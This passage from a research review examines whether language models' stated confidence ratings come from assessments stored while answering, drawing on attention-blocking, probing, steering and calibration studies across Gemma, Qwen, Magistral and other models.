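Hiding the question and answer from the final colon made no more difference than hiding an irrelevant token. Hiding the line break made about twice as much difference as hiding an irrelevant token. The last row suggests that the line break gets its information from the answer, since information passes from the answer to the line break six to eight layers before it passes from the line break to the final colon.

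The effects are modest, however. About 79% of the ratings stayed the same when the researchers hid the line break from the final colon. Information may still have reached the colon through the few tokens in between, or in layers where the line break was not hidden. Because of this second possibility, the researchers advise caution about null results.

In the main prompt, hiding the question and answer from the final colon again changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than the control. This null result is stronger because the researchers blocked the connection in every layer. But hiding the line break from the final colon also had no effect. They think the information reached the colon indirectly, because more than a hundred tokens lie between the two positions and any of them could relay it.

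To test this, they blocked every later token from attending to the line break. This changed 20% of the ratings, so the line break does matter in the main prompt. They then blocked every later token from attending to the answer, with and without an exception for the line break.

| Hidden from every later token | Ratings changed | Ratings changed if the line break could still see it |
|---|---|---|
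| The last answer token | 50% | 20% |
| All the answer tokens | 70% | 40% |

Letting only the line break read the answer was enough to keep many of the ratings from changing. This is good evidence that the line break gathers information about the answer and passes it on. But 40% of the ratings still changed, so the later tokens normally get some information from the answer that the line break does not supply.

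### Other places where evaluation could happen

The 40% figure points to a gap in the case against on-request computation. The final colon is the last token of the request, which in the main prompt begins more than a hundred tokens earlier. In Gemma, any token between the instruction to classify its confidence and the final colon could attend to the answer, evaluate it and pass the result to the colon. This would also be on-request computation, but blocking only the final colon's attention to the answer could not detect it.

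The steering results give some evidence against this possibility, because steering at the template colon had no effect. But the template colon is only one of many tokens where such a process could happen. The short prompt has far fewer of these tokens, although a few remain between the line break and the final colon. Some of the changed ratings may also be side effects of cutting so many connections at once.

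Steering at the last answer token also changed the ratings. In a related experiment on error detection, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found that noising the line break alone had no effect on Gemma's yes-or-no verdicts about its answers. Noising both the line break and the last answer token did more damage in the middle layers than noising the last answer token alone, so the two positions seem to hold overlapping information. The line break is therefore one of at least two places where the model holds its assessment. Both positions come before the request, so this does not support the on-request account.

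Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant pathway and leave open whether there are others. "Dominant" may be too strong. Giving the line break access to the answer reduced the share of changed ratings from 70% to 40%, which makes it a major route but doesn't show that it outweighs all the others combined. The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that evaluation begins at the final colon.

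### How much the stored activations explain

Interventions show where the model uses a signal, but they reveal less about what the signal contains. Six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities (the mean, lowest, highest, first, last and variance) explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's confidence ratings, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The lowest log-probability, which belongs to the answer's least certain token, explained about 10% on its own, so the other five summaries added almost nothing.

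For comparison, Gemma's ratings of the same answers in the earlier run explained 40% of the variance in its later ratings, about as much as the extra contribution of the line break.

The 38% figure also depends on how the researchers trained the probe. In another analysis with a different probe setting, line-break activations explained about 75% of the variance in the ratings, and activations just before the answer explained about 20%. The activations before the answer thus seem to contain some information related to the later rating, but Gemma doesn't appear to take the rating directly from them, since interventions there had no effect.

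These percentages don't measure how much the model's rating causally depends on the line break. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, as it did at the token after the line break.

### Other prompts and models

The pattern held when the researchers asked Gemma for a whole number from 0 to 100, and when they used mathematics problems instead of trivia. Gemma got only 40.2% of the mathematics problems right, so the result does not depend on a high success rate. The swap results were weaker on the MMLU exam questions. High-confidence donors raised ratings more than low-confidence donors lowered them, and part of the effect was a trend that was not significant. The researchers suggest that this imbalance arose because Gemma gave mostly high ratings on these questions.

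Qwen 2.5 7B also showed effects at the line break and later effects at the final colon, though steering worked less well than in Gemma. Because Qwen used a narrower range of ratings, the researchers had to compare answers rated "Likely" with answers rated "Unlikely". They report steering, patching, noising and swap experiments for Qwen, but they report attention blocking, which gives the most direct evidence against on-request computation, only for Gemma.

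The experiments also prompted the model to give its rating without reasoning first. The researchers defend this choice by noting that people who use models to grade answers often suppress reasoning to save money, and that even a model that reasons in writing must rely on internal signals to switch from one line of thought to another. Both points are fair, but a model that writes "I'm not sure about this" before giving a rating can also use those words as information about its uncertainty.

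Mistral's Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion weights and 40 layers, provides a partial test. The model reasoned for up to 1,024 tokens and then answered. The researchers then showed it the question, its reasoning and its answer, and asked for a confidence rating without further reasoning. They studied the position of the line break at the end of the whole response.

Patching gave the same result as before: when the question, reasoning and answer were scrambled, restoring the line break brought back a substantial part of the rating, while restoring the next token did not. Swaps at the line break also moved ratings toward the donor's level, mainly upward. Magistral had rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", so high-confidence answers had little room to rise, and low-confidence donors were scarce.

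Noising the line break, however, had no more effect than noising the next token. Probing showed that information about the coming rating increased during the reasoning and peaked at its last token, where it was about as strong as at the line break. The researchers infer from this that the final colon can get the information directly from the reasoning when the line break is unavailable.

That explanation fits the data, but it weakens the argument for a single store. In Magistral, the line break can supply confidence without being necessary for it. If the final colon reads directly from the reasoning, the model could be retrieving assessments it made while reasoning, or evaluating the reasoning when asked for its confidence. Blocking the final colon's access to the reasoning would be one way to find out, but the results for Magistral cover only patching, noising, swaps and probes.

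The researchers also kept the wording of each prompt fixed, so they did not test paraphrases or instructions to reply "confidently" or "uncertainly". Such an instruction might change what the model stores about its answer, or only how the model converts a stored assessment into a rating.

### Evidence from other researchers

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the result yet. Two other studies of confidence inside language models both suggest that part of a rating may come from the final stage.

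In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence in wrong answers. They used a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 3 billion weights. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. At the last token of the prompt, before the model produced any digit of its rating, they measured how strongly it favoured high ratings such as 85 over low ones such as 15.

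One study paired each prompt containing a wrong answer with a second prompt containing the correct answer instead. It focused on cases in which this substitution sharply lowered the model's confidence, and found that about 3,000 of the model's more than 500,000 internal connections accounted for most of the difference. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high ratings. The most important components were mostly in the middle and late layers, and were largely the same for different sets of questions.

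Zhao and colleagues suggest that these components may make the model highly confident by default, whether or not its answer is correct. In one test, the researchers reduced the contribution of ten components at the last token by subtracting an average overconfidence pattern. This lowered the Qwen model's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 on one set of questions.

The components write their signal at the last token, which is consistent with both on-request and answer-time computation. Even if the model assesses its answer while producing it, something at the last token must still turn the stored assessment into a number. The researchers removed and adjusted components only at that position, so they would not have detected an assessment stored at an earlier token. The two findings are compatible if the model retrieves an assessment of the answer and then raises the rating by default. In that case, the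 number a user sees comes partly from a stored assessment and partly from computation on request.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) also suggests a mixed origin. It examines features, internal patterns that researchers label by the kind of text that activates them. When a model reported uncertainty, the influential features were concentrated in the answer part of the prompt, at layers 22 to 35, and many had labels such as "could" and "possible". None of the most influential features came from the part of the prompt that set constraints on the reply. When the model reported certainty, that part contributed a small but consistent group of features, with labels such as "is" and "not".

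The last two or three layers used mostly the same features in both cases, so the paper concludes that the difference between certainty and uncertainty arises in earlier layers. This fits answer-time computation better for doubtful ratings than for confident ones, because a doubtful rating seems to depend on the answer, while a confident one may also depend partly on the prompt's wording. The finding shows where influential features lie, not that the model had finished its assessment before reaching the request.

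### Stored for this answer

A "cached" assessment applies only to the current text. If the user starts a new conversation about badgers' setts, the model does not use the activations for the hare's nest.

The experiments also suggest that the assessment depends on the answer. Scrambling the answer made Gemma's confidence collapse, although its weights and the question stayed the same. Blocking the line break's access to the answer also changed some of the ratings. A rating based only on a stored figure for how often Gemma gets questions about animals right would have stayed the same under both interventions, provided the figure was still available at the final colon.

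The stored assessment may still include standing knowledge of which questions are hard, which the model could carry forward from the question to the line break.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' confidence ratings from before and after they answered, using 1,800 samples in each subject area. Ratings given afterwards were nearly always better calibrated and better at predicting correctness, but the improvement was generally modest. It was largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal whether a solution is consistent. This suggests that on many other questions, a model's confidence may be nearly as informative before it answers as after.

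The five interventions on Gemma can't show how much of the stored assessment concerns the question and how much the answer. Scrambling an answer turns it into nonsense, and a model could rate nonsense low without being able to tell a good answer from a plausible bad one. The researchers never kept the question the same and swapped in a plausible wrong answer, such as "burrow" instead of "form" for the hare question.

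## Whether a report tracks the particular answer

Researchers can test whether a rating depends on the answer by collecting different answers to the same question, such as "form" and "burrow", and comparing their ratings. In most experiments the model answers each question only once, so researchers can't make this comparison directly.

### Two ways for confidence to match correctness

The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together. Let $C$ be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the question. The covariance of confidence and correctness then splits into two parts:

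$$\text{Cov}(C,Y) = \text{Cov}\big(E[C \mid q],\, E[Y \mid q]\big) + E\big[\text{Cov}(C,Y \mid q)\big].$$

Here $E[C \mid q]$ is the model's average confidence over many answers to one question, and $E[Y \mid q]$ is its success rate on that question. The first term is positive if the model is more confident, on average, about questions it usually gets right. The model can do this using only information about the question. The second term is positive if, among answers to the same question, right ones tend to get higher ratings than wrong ones, which requires information about the particular answer.

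For a question with success rate $p$, the quantity averaged in the second term is

$$\text{Cov}(C,Y \mid q) = p(1-p)\,(\bar{c}_{\text{right}} - \bar{c}_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where $\bar{c}_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar{c}_{\text{wrong}}$ are the model's average ratings of its right and wrong answers to that question.

For example, a model might answer one of two equally frequent questions correctly 90% of the time and the other 50% of the time.

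| What the model reports | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The question's success rate | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Halfway between the success rate and a perfect verdict | 0.04 | 0.085 | 0.125 |
| A perfect verdict: 100% if right, 0% if wrong | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

In the second row, the model's stated confidence is 90% for one question and 50% for the other. Each figure is 0.2 from the mean of 0.7, so the model scores 0.2² = 0.04. A perfect judge of answers also averages 90% and 50% on the two questions, so it scores the same 0.04. It gains a further 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on the first question and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the second, which average 0.17.

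The model in the second row has an AUROC of 0.74 without any contribution from the second term. This is at least as high as Gemma 3 27B's AUROC on trivia.

The third row corresponds to a training target from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They sampled 50 answers to each of many mathematics questions from Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. They set each answer's target to the average of the question's success rate, which is the share of the 50 answers that were right, and the answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. On a question with a 90% success rate, a right answer gets a target of 95% and a wrong one 45%. Wang and colleagues prove that a model able to use only the question would still do best by stating the success rate, so averaging the two does not harm calibration.

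Their data also show how little the second term can contribute. The model got many questions right every time or wrong every time, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. On these questions $p(1-p)$ is zero, and no rating can gain anything from the second term.

Covariance also depends on how widely a model spreads its ratings. A model that gives 91% to right answers and 90% to wrong ones ranks them perfectly but has a tiny covariance. The second term's sign and share of the total are therefore more informative than its size.

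### Why one answer per question cannot separate the terms

A researcher who collects one answer per question has only one rating and one mark for each question. She can't calculate the second term, because she never sees both a right and a wrong answer to the same question. If she applies the formula anyway, the covariance within each question is zero and the first term equals the total, even if the model judges answers perfectly.

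A table with one fixed number per question could reproduce any such set of ratings. A researcher can make this explanation less plausible by controlling for question difficulty, but the control is only as good as her measure of difficulty.

Asking the model the same question again helps only if its answer changes. In many of the experiments below, the model always chose its most probable next token, which gives the same answer every time. A researcher can get different answers by sampling tokens at random or by writing alternative answers herself. Written alternatives show whether a rating responds to the answer, but they don't give the second term for the model's own answers, because the researcher decides how often the wrong ones appear.

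### Confidence before and after answering

A confidence rating that a model gives before it answers can't depend on the written answer, so the improvement in ratings given afterwards might measure how much information they take from that answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compared ratings given before and after answering in two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and five open models with up to 32 billion weights.

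The commercial and open models both had an average AUROC of 0.61 on factual questions before answering. On mathematics, the commercial models rose from 0.61 before answering to 0.77 afterwards, while the open models rose only from 0.59 to 0.62. On logic problems, the commercial models did slightly better before answering, at 0.73.

The improvement in mathematics may come from better question-level information rather than from judging the answer. Working through a problem may reveal that it is harder than it looked, and the model could then lower its rating for any answer to it. Comparing ratings before and after answering can also understate answer-level information, because a model may partly determine its answer while it reads the question, and its first rating could then already reflect that answer. With one fixed answer per question, the comparison can't distinguish these possibilities.

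The same paper cites work by Cencerrado and colleagues in which linear probes trained on a model's activations before it answers predict whether it will succeed. The paper's own tests on the open models compared the models' stated ratings with probes trained on the activations at the end of each request for confidence.

| Subject | Probe's AUROC advantage before answering | After answering |
|---|---|---|
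| Factual questions | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Logic | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Stated ratings therefore left out much of the information a probe could detect, even when the model had seen only the question.

The paper then trained a predictor on activations from before the answer to reproduce the scores of a probe that read them afterwards. The predictor recovered much of the improvement in calibration that had seemed to depend on the finished answer, so that part was predictable from the question. But a predictor can improve calibration by getting the general level of confidence right, so this result is weaker evidence of how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

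### Whether a model flags its own errors

A different test uses error detection. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence in each answer. In a separate prompt, Gemma was given each question with its own answer and said whether the answer was correct. It then answered the question again.

Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors. Among the wrong answers, its earlier verbal confidence ratings helped predict which errors it would catch (AUROC 0.737). The answer's token log-probability did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.481) and added nothing to a prediction that already used verbal confidence.

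This is good evidence that the rating and the later verdict share a source that log-probabilities don't capture, but weaker evidence that the rating tracks the answer's correctness. Every answer in the comparison is wrong, so the 0.737 measures only how well two of Gemma's judgements agree. They could agree because Gemma gives low ratings and unfavourable verdicts to any answer about an obscure subject.

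The researchers did control for question-level knowledge in a related analysis. They estimated P(IK), the probability that Gemma knows the answer to a question, and added it to their predictions. The activations at the post-answer position still helped predict whether Gemma would change its answer and whether the second answer would be right. But this analysis tested the activations, so it doesn't show that the verbal rating holds more than question-level information.

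They also report that the weights of the error-detection probe and the P(IK) probe are nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity 0.007), and conclude that the error signal is not just a proxy for difficulty. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because two probes can use different directions and still give correlated scores if the activations along those directions tend to vary together.

A stronger test used foils, wrong answers that the researchers supplied. Some were plausible ("hard" foils) and others were unrelated to the question. Gemma's $d'$, which measures how well its verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones, was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 for hard foils and 5.08 for unrelated foils. The approximate acceptance rates in the last two rows follow from these values and the published measure of how readily Gemma said "yes".

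| Wrong answer shown to Gemma | Share it accepted |
|---|---|
| Its own | 68% |
| A hard foil | About 31% |
| An unrelated foil | About 1% |

Gemma must have used the proposed answer, because a verdict based on the question alone would not fall from 31% to 1% as the answer became absurd. These were yes-or-no verdicts, so extending the result to stated confidence is an inference, though a reasonable one given how closely the verdicts and stated confidence agree.

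Gemma accepted its own errors far more often than the foils. A model's own wrong answer is usually the wrong answer most plausible to it, so researchers could not easily write a foil that it would be less likely to reject. This is a simpler explanation than Gemma favouring answers because it gave them, though that is also possible.

On the second attempts, Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted, so a low rating was a sign that it would abandon its answer. About a third of the changes led to the right answer, but verbal confidence hardly predicted which ones (AUROC 0.524).

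Even so, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma always chose its most probable next token, so the researchers argue that the improvement can't have come from random sampling, and that a separate evaluation must have changed how the model assessed the alternatives. The new prompt could also explain part of the improvement. It included the first answer and a question about whether that answer was correct, which would change the probabilities of other answers even without a good evaluation.

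### Replacing the answer

To find the sources of overconfidence, Zhao and colleagues used questions on which replacing a wrong answer with the true one sharply lowered Qwen2.5 3B's confidence. They also tried three other replacements, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. For example, the model had answered "architect" to the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?"

| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference for high ratings |
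|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| The true answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated answer | Board game | −8.68 |

The last column gives the change in the difference between the average logits for high and low ratings (high minus low). A fall of 8 is very large.

The ratings depended on the answer. If the model had rated only the question, or had always stated its usual figure, replacing the answer would have made no difference. But the ratings hardly depended on whether the replacement was true. Answers of the wrong kind, such as "board game" for an occupation, reduced the preference for high ratings about as much as the correct answer did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in its own answer, whether or not that answer is true.

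The choice of cases limits this conclusion. The researchers looked only at questions where substituting the correct answer lowered the model's confidence, and set aside those where it raised it. If the model favors "architect" unusually strongly, we would expect every alternative to lower its confidence. In the cases they set aside, the ten most influential components inside the model were completely different. The substitutions therefore explain one kind of overconfidence but don't show how common it is.

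They also cite *ADVICE*, a 2026 paper by KiJung Seo, Sehun Lim and Taeuk Kim, as behavioural evidence that verbal confidence is largely independent of the answer. The substitutions count against a strong version of this claim, that the rating stays the same whatever the answer is. They are consistent with a weaker version, that the rating changes with the answer but depends little on whether the answer is right.

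Gemma rejected nearly all unrelated foils, which looks quite different from Qwen's response to "board game". Gemma has nine times as many weights as Qwen, but the experiments also differ in almost every other way. One counted yes-or-no verdicts, and the other measured a preference among ratings in specially chosen cases. Running both tests on both models would show whether the larger model evaluates answers better or only had an easier task.

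### Default levels

A confidence rating can vary with the answer and still stay close to a habitual level. Wang and colleagues had three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, answer mathematics questions ten times each and rate their confidence in every answer. In all three models, fewer than 5% of the ratings were below 0.5. Most were one of a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong. The researchers call this distribution a confidence prior because it exists before any training on confidence.

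A default of this kind is constant, so it adds nothing to either term of the covariance, but it can still account for most of the number a user sees.

The default is also hard to train away. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a method that gives each answer the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one and $c$ is the stated confidence. The model would do best by matching its ratings to its chances. During training its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not improve, and the number of different ratings it tried on each question stayed low.

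Their explanation is that the model learns only from ratings it actually gives. If it states a rating $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, training adjusts the score behind that rating by an amount proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the average reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average over all the ratings the model might state. Suppose the model says "30%" once in a thousand answers. Even if 30% would be the ideal rating, the factor $\pi_i$ shrinks the push toward it to a thousandth of the possible gain. The model can meanwhile improve its average calibration by moving from 95% to 90% on everything.

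After training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model barely adjusts its ratings to the difficulty of whole question sets, so the default limits even the first term.

Across the paper's eight mathematics test sets, however, the same training method raised the average AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824, so the model got better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers first taught it the halfway targets described above, the AUROC reached 0.863 and the ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086.

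Teaching the model the halfway targets without the later training lowered its ECE on other subjects (general reasoning and trivia) from 0.469 to 0.255, but also lowered its AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. The model's default confidence had dropped, and its confidence scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones slightly less well.

The correction for overconfidence that Zhao and colleagues devised also points to a default. Subtracting the same fixed pattern for every answer lowered Qwen2.5 7B's ECE from 0.647 to 0.068 on one question set, which is possible only if much of the error is shared across answers. They measured calibration and Brier scores but not AUROC, so their results don't show whether the corrected ratings were any better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

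### Commitment against correctness

If a rating does respond to the answer, it may be responding to something other than the answer's chance of being right. In his experiments on commitment, Kumaran measured how much better a rating predicted the model's later decision to give or withhold its answer than it predicted correctness. He called the difference the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

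Across four models answering two question sets without long reasoning, the gap for verbal confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.26. For confidence calculated from the probability of the chosen option, the gap was near zero or negative in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set. The pattern held when Kumaran removed a warning from the abstention prompt, so the warning can't explain it.

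He also found that, after allowing for the other factors, whether the model would later commit to the answer accounted for 11% to 48% of the remaining variation in the ratings, while whether the answer was right accounted for at most 5%.

As Kumaran points out, a gap between how well ratings predict a model's decisions and how well they predict correctness doesn't by itself show that the ratings measure something other than correctness. Suppose a model rates half its answers at 60% and half at 80%, with perfect calibration, and withholds every answer rated below 70%. Its ratings predict its decisions with an AUROC of 1. They predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.62, because 60% of the lower-rated answers are right and 20% of the higher-rated ones are wrong. The gap is 0.38, even though every rating is a calibrated estimate of correctness.

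This is why Kumaran also tested the part of the ratings that option probabilities could not predict. This remainder predicted commitment but not correctness, and in several combinations answers with a lower remainder were slightly more often right. He infers a separate readiness to commit.

Kumaran argues that if ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither outcome. That holds if the noise affects only the rating. But in both accounts he compares, the model withholds an answer when its rating falls below a threshold, so any error in the rating also affects the decision. If a model wrongly estimates that "form" is unlikely to be correct, it will rate "form" low and withhold it, and the error will predict the decision without predicting whether the answer is correct.

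The remainder could therefore reflect a readiness to commit that is unrelated to evaluating answers, or evaluations that are repeatable but often wrong. Both readings support his practical conclusion that a high rating is better evidence of what the model will do with its answer than of whether the answer is correct. They differ on whether the model was in effect estimating correctness.

Activations from Gemma 4 31B help show that the signal involves the answer. Kumaran trained probes on them at the last token of the question and just after the answer, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining.

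| What the probe predicts | AUROC at the end of the question | AUROC after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is correct | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Whether the model will commit to it | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The question alone partly predicted the later decision, but most of the information appeared afterwards. Further processing of the question could explain some of the increase, since the later position follows more text and computation. But that seems unlikely to raise the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.94 if the answer played no part.

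The activations after the answer also fell into two fairly distinct groups along the direction that predicted the decision. The smaller group held 15.7% of the trials, and Gemma later withheld 15.3% of its answers. So the activations already separated answers to give from answers to withhold, almost categorically, before the model was offered that choice.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

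A report that follows commitment could still be useful if the model's commitments are sensible. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) studied how models decide whether to commit to an answer. GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and got 63.7% right. When the researchers added a fifth option, to abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of the same questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

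Abstaining therefore improved accuracy, but it left many questions unanswered. GPT-4o declined to answer more than half of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose by about five percentage points.

The main confidence measure was the calibrated probability of the chosen option from the first run, when the model could not abstain. The researchers compared it with a measure of question difficulty, obtained by having GPT-4o answer each question 20 times with the options in different orders. This difficulty measure is close to the $E[Y \mid q]$ of the decomposition, and few of the other experiments include anything similar. Confidence predicted abstention much better than difficulty did. In a statistical model with both, difficulty added little. In a model that also included other features of the question, the standardised effect of confidence was about ten times as large as any other.

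So GPT-4o's decision to abstain depended not only on a fixed difficulty for each question but also on how the model divided its probability between the options on a particular presentation. The main result concerns token probabilities, but the researchers report that verbal confidence independently predicted abstention in all four models they tested, even though it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did. This agrees with Kumaran's later finding.

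To get causal evidence, researchers pushed Gemma 3 27B's activations toward those of high-confidence or low-confidence trials. Gemma abstained 7.0% of the time with the strongest push toward confidence and 66.5% of the time with the strongest push toward doubt. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered was 53.7% and 59.2%, respectively.

However, the researchers defined high confidence as a large margin between the best real option and the option to abstain. A pattern built from that contrast probably includes a tendency to abstain as well as doubt about the answer, so adding it would change the abstention rate even if Gemma normally made little use of confidence. The researchers attributed about two thirds of the effect to a shift of probability between the real options and abstaining. That doesn't remove the problem, because the pattern's definition already includes such a shift.

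### How far the findings fit together

Most of the findings make sense if a report follows how strongly the model favours its answer. Gemma's error detection then looks much like Kumaran's result on commitment, because calling an answer correct and giving it to a user are both decisions to stand by it. Even among Gemma's wrong answers, verbal confidence predicted which ones the model called correct. Qwen's result with "architect" would also fit, since the model favoured every substitute less.

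This reading also explains how ratings can depend heavily on the answer and yet add little to the second term. Suppose a model answers the hare question with "burrow" 60% of the time and "form" 40% of the time, and rates them 80% and 50% respectively. The rating is fresh in the strong sense, because a different answer to the same question gets a different number. But the wrong answer gets the higher rating, so the question contributes

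$$0.4 \times 0.6 \times (0.5 - 0.8) = -0.072.$$

If the model favoured "form" to the same degree, the contribution would be +0.072. The second term's average over many questions depends on how often the model's favourite answer is right, and a mixture of the two cases could bring it close to zero. A researcher who saw only that average might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored its answers.

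A model can have a default confidence level and still give ratings that track the particular answer, since it can lower its usual rating a little for answers it favours less. Effects of question difficulty are also compatible with such tracking. When a question is hard, a model will often favour no answer strongly, so its ratings will be lower whichever answer it gives.

Token log-probabilities did not predict which errors Gemma flagged, as they should have if its ratings followed only the probability it gave its answer. Favouring an answer on a second look must therefore differ from giving it a high probability while writing it, at least on free-text trivia. In Kumaran's experiments, the information that ratings added was unrelated to correctness, but he used multiple-choice questions, where option probabilities are unusually clean. On free-text questions, the second look might still add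 information about correctness.

Wang and colleagues collected ten rated answers per question, which could be used to estimate the second term directly for three models, although only for mathematics. Their main results are AUROCs over whole question sets, which mix the ranking of questions with the ranking of answers to the same question.

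## Whether a model knows its own accuracy better than another model does

A rating can depend on the answer and still contain only information that another model could have supplied. Suppose a model answers "burrow" to the hare question and rates that answer at 40%. If a second model also rates "burrow" at 40%, the first model's rating may reflect only general knowledge about hares.

An uncertainty signal can be learned or computed for each answer whether or not other models share it, so two inferences that people draw from this comparison are unreliable. One is that if all models are unsure about the same questions, each may be drawing on standing knowledge of what models find hard. The other is that if a model predicts its own mistakes better than other models can, it seems to have privileged access to its own state.

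| | Other models have it too | Only this model has it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned before the question | Questions about rare animal words are hard | This model is worse at animal words than other models |
| Worked out for this question | "Burrow" fits hares badly | This model failed to recall the word "form" |

### What a shared or a model-specific signal can show

A signal from a model's own behaviour can mostly reflect which problems are hard for models in general. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) rewrote mathematics problems in seven ways that kept their meaning and measured how often a model's answers to the seven versions disagreed. Although this measure uses only one model's answers, its rank correlation with the share of other models that failed the problem averaged 0.53 to 0.56. The average was still 0.49 among problems the model had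 solved. A model that consulted its own state could therefore produce ratings that look as if they came from common knowledge about difficulty.

A model-specific signal doesn't require access to a state either, since it may be only a habit. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compares six models on matching answers to their authors' ages. The models' average stated confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100. A rating was a much better guide to which model produced it than to whether the answer was right. DeepSeek V4 averaged 88.0, and its ratings had a standard deviation of only 5.2 points.

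A model's advantage in judging its own accuracy may also come from learned facts about the model. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a method that estimates confidence from a store of the model's past attempts. To control for how hard the questions are for models in general, the paper compares only questions that the same fraction of three other models had solved. The estimates still ranked attempts better than chance in 35 of 36 tests, and their AUROC was 0.05 higher than that of verbal confidence. Another model's record did not provide this model-specific information. The method also uses the model's written reflection on its new attempt, so the estimate isn't based only on standing knowledge, but the model-specific part comes from the record.

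Finally, a model may predict itself well only because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this objection to earlier claims of introspection.

### Twenty models asked what they can answer

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) reports the broadest test of model-specific confidence. It covers 20 models from seven developers, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and six question sets on general facts, exam subjects, legal contracts, two levels of competition mathematics and scientific programming. In the main prompt, the researchers showed a model a question and asked whether it could answer correctly without help. The model gave a brief explanation, then a yes or no. The models answered the questions separately from making these predictions.

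The researchers looked at whether a model can judge how well it can do on a particular question without attempting it, and in a way specific to that model. They first asked how much the models' judgements had in common.

Ordinary correlation is misleading here because some models say "yes" much more often than others. Suppose two models rank 100 questions in the same order of difficulty, but one says "yes" to the easiest 30 and the other to the easiest 80. The correlation between their replies is only 0.33, even though their rankings are identical.

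Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation. This method assumes that each model has a hidden score for each question and answers "yes" when the score passes that model's own threshold. It estimates how strongly two models' hidden scores correlate from the pattern of agreements and disagreements between their answers. Factor analysis then finds the common score that explains the most variation in all the models' hidden scores, then a second score that explains the most of what remains, and so on.

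The first factor accounted for 55% of the variation on SQuAD, a set of factual questions from which the researchers had removed the accompanying Wikipedia passages, and 48% on exam questions. If the judgements of 20 models were unrelated, each factor would account for about 5%. The models largely shared one scale of difficulty and differed mainly in their thresholds. A model that said "yes" unusually often on one question set also tended to do so on others, which again looks like a default level.

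The second factor on SQuAD accounted for 29%, which seems high if there is only one shared scale. The researchers attribute much of it to models that nearly always said "yes" or nearly always said "no", because such replies reveal little about the hidden scores and make the estimates noisy. On the contract questions, the first two factors were nearly equal, at 36% and 31%. The mathematics and programming data violated the method's assumptions, so the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

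### Questions on which models differ

A shared scale would be useful if it matched the models' actual ability. The researchers ran the same analysis on right and wrong answers and gave each question one score for how answerable the models rated it and another for how well they answered it. On SQuAD, the two scores had a correlation of 0.591. The correlation fell to 0.230 when the researchers kept only contentious questions, for which between 10% and 90% of the models responded "yes" and between 10% and 90% answered correctly.

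Much of the agreement between confidence and performance thus came from questions that nearly every model could answer or nearly every model failed. But removing the easiest and hardest cases lowers almost any correlation, even if the underlying relationship is unchanged. By a standard formula for this effect, the spread in question difficulty would have to shrink to about a third of its original size to explain the whole drop, so the effect may explain only part of it. The paper also reports 1,015 contentious SQuAD questions, which is hard to reconcile with a sample of 1,000.

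On contentious questions, the correlation was close to zero for contracts and both mathematics sets. The one clear exception came on the easier mathematics set with a second prompt, in which the researchers told models that they had solved a problem with the help of a worked solution and asked whether they could have solved it without that help. The correlation for this prompt fell only from 0.360 to 0.344.

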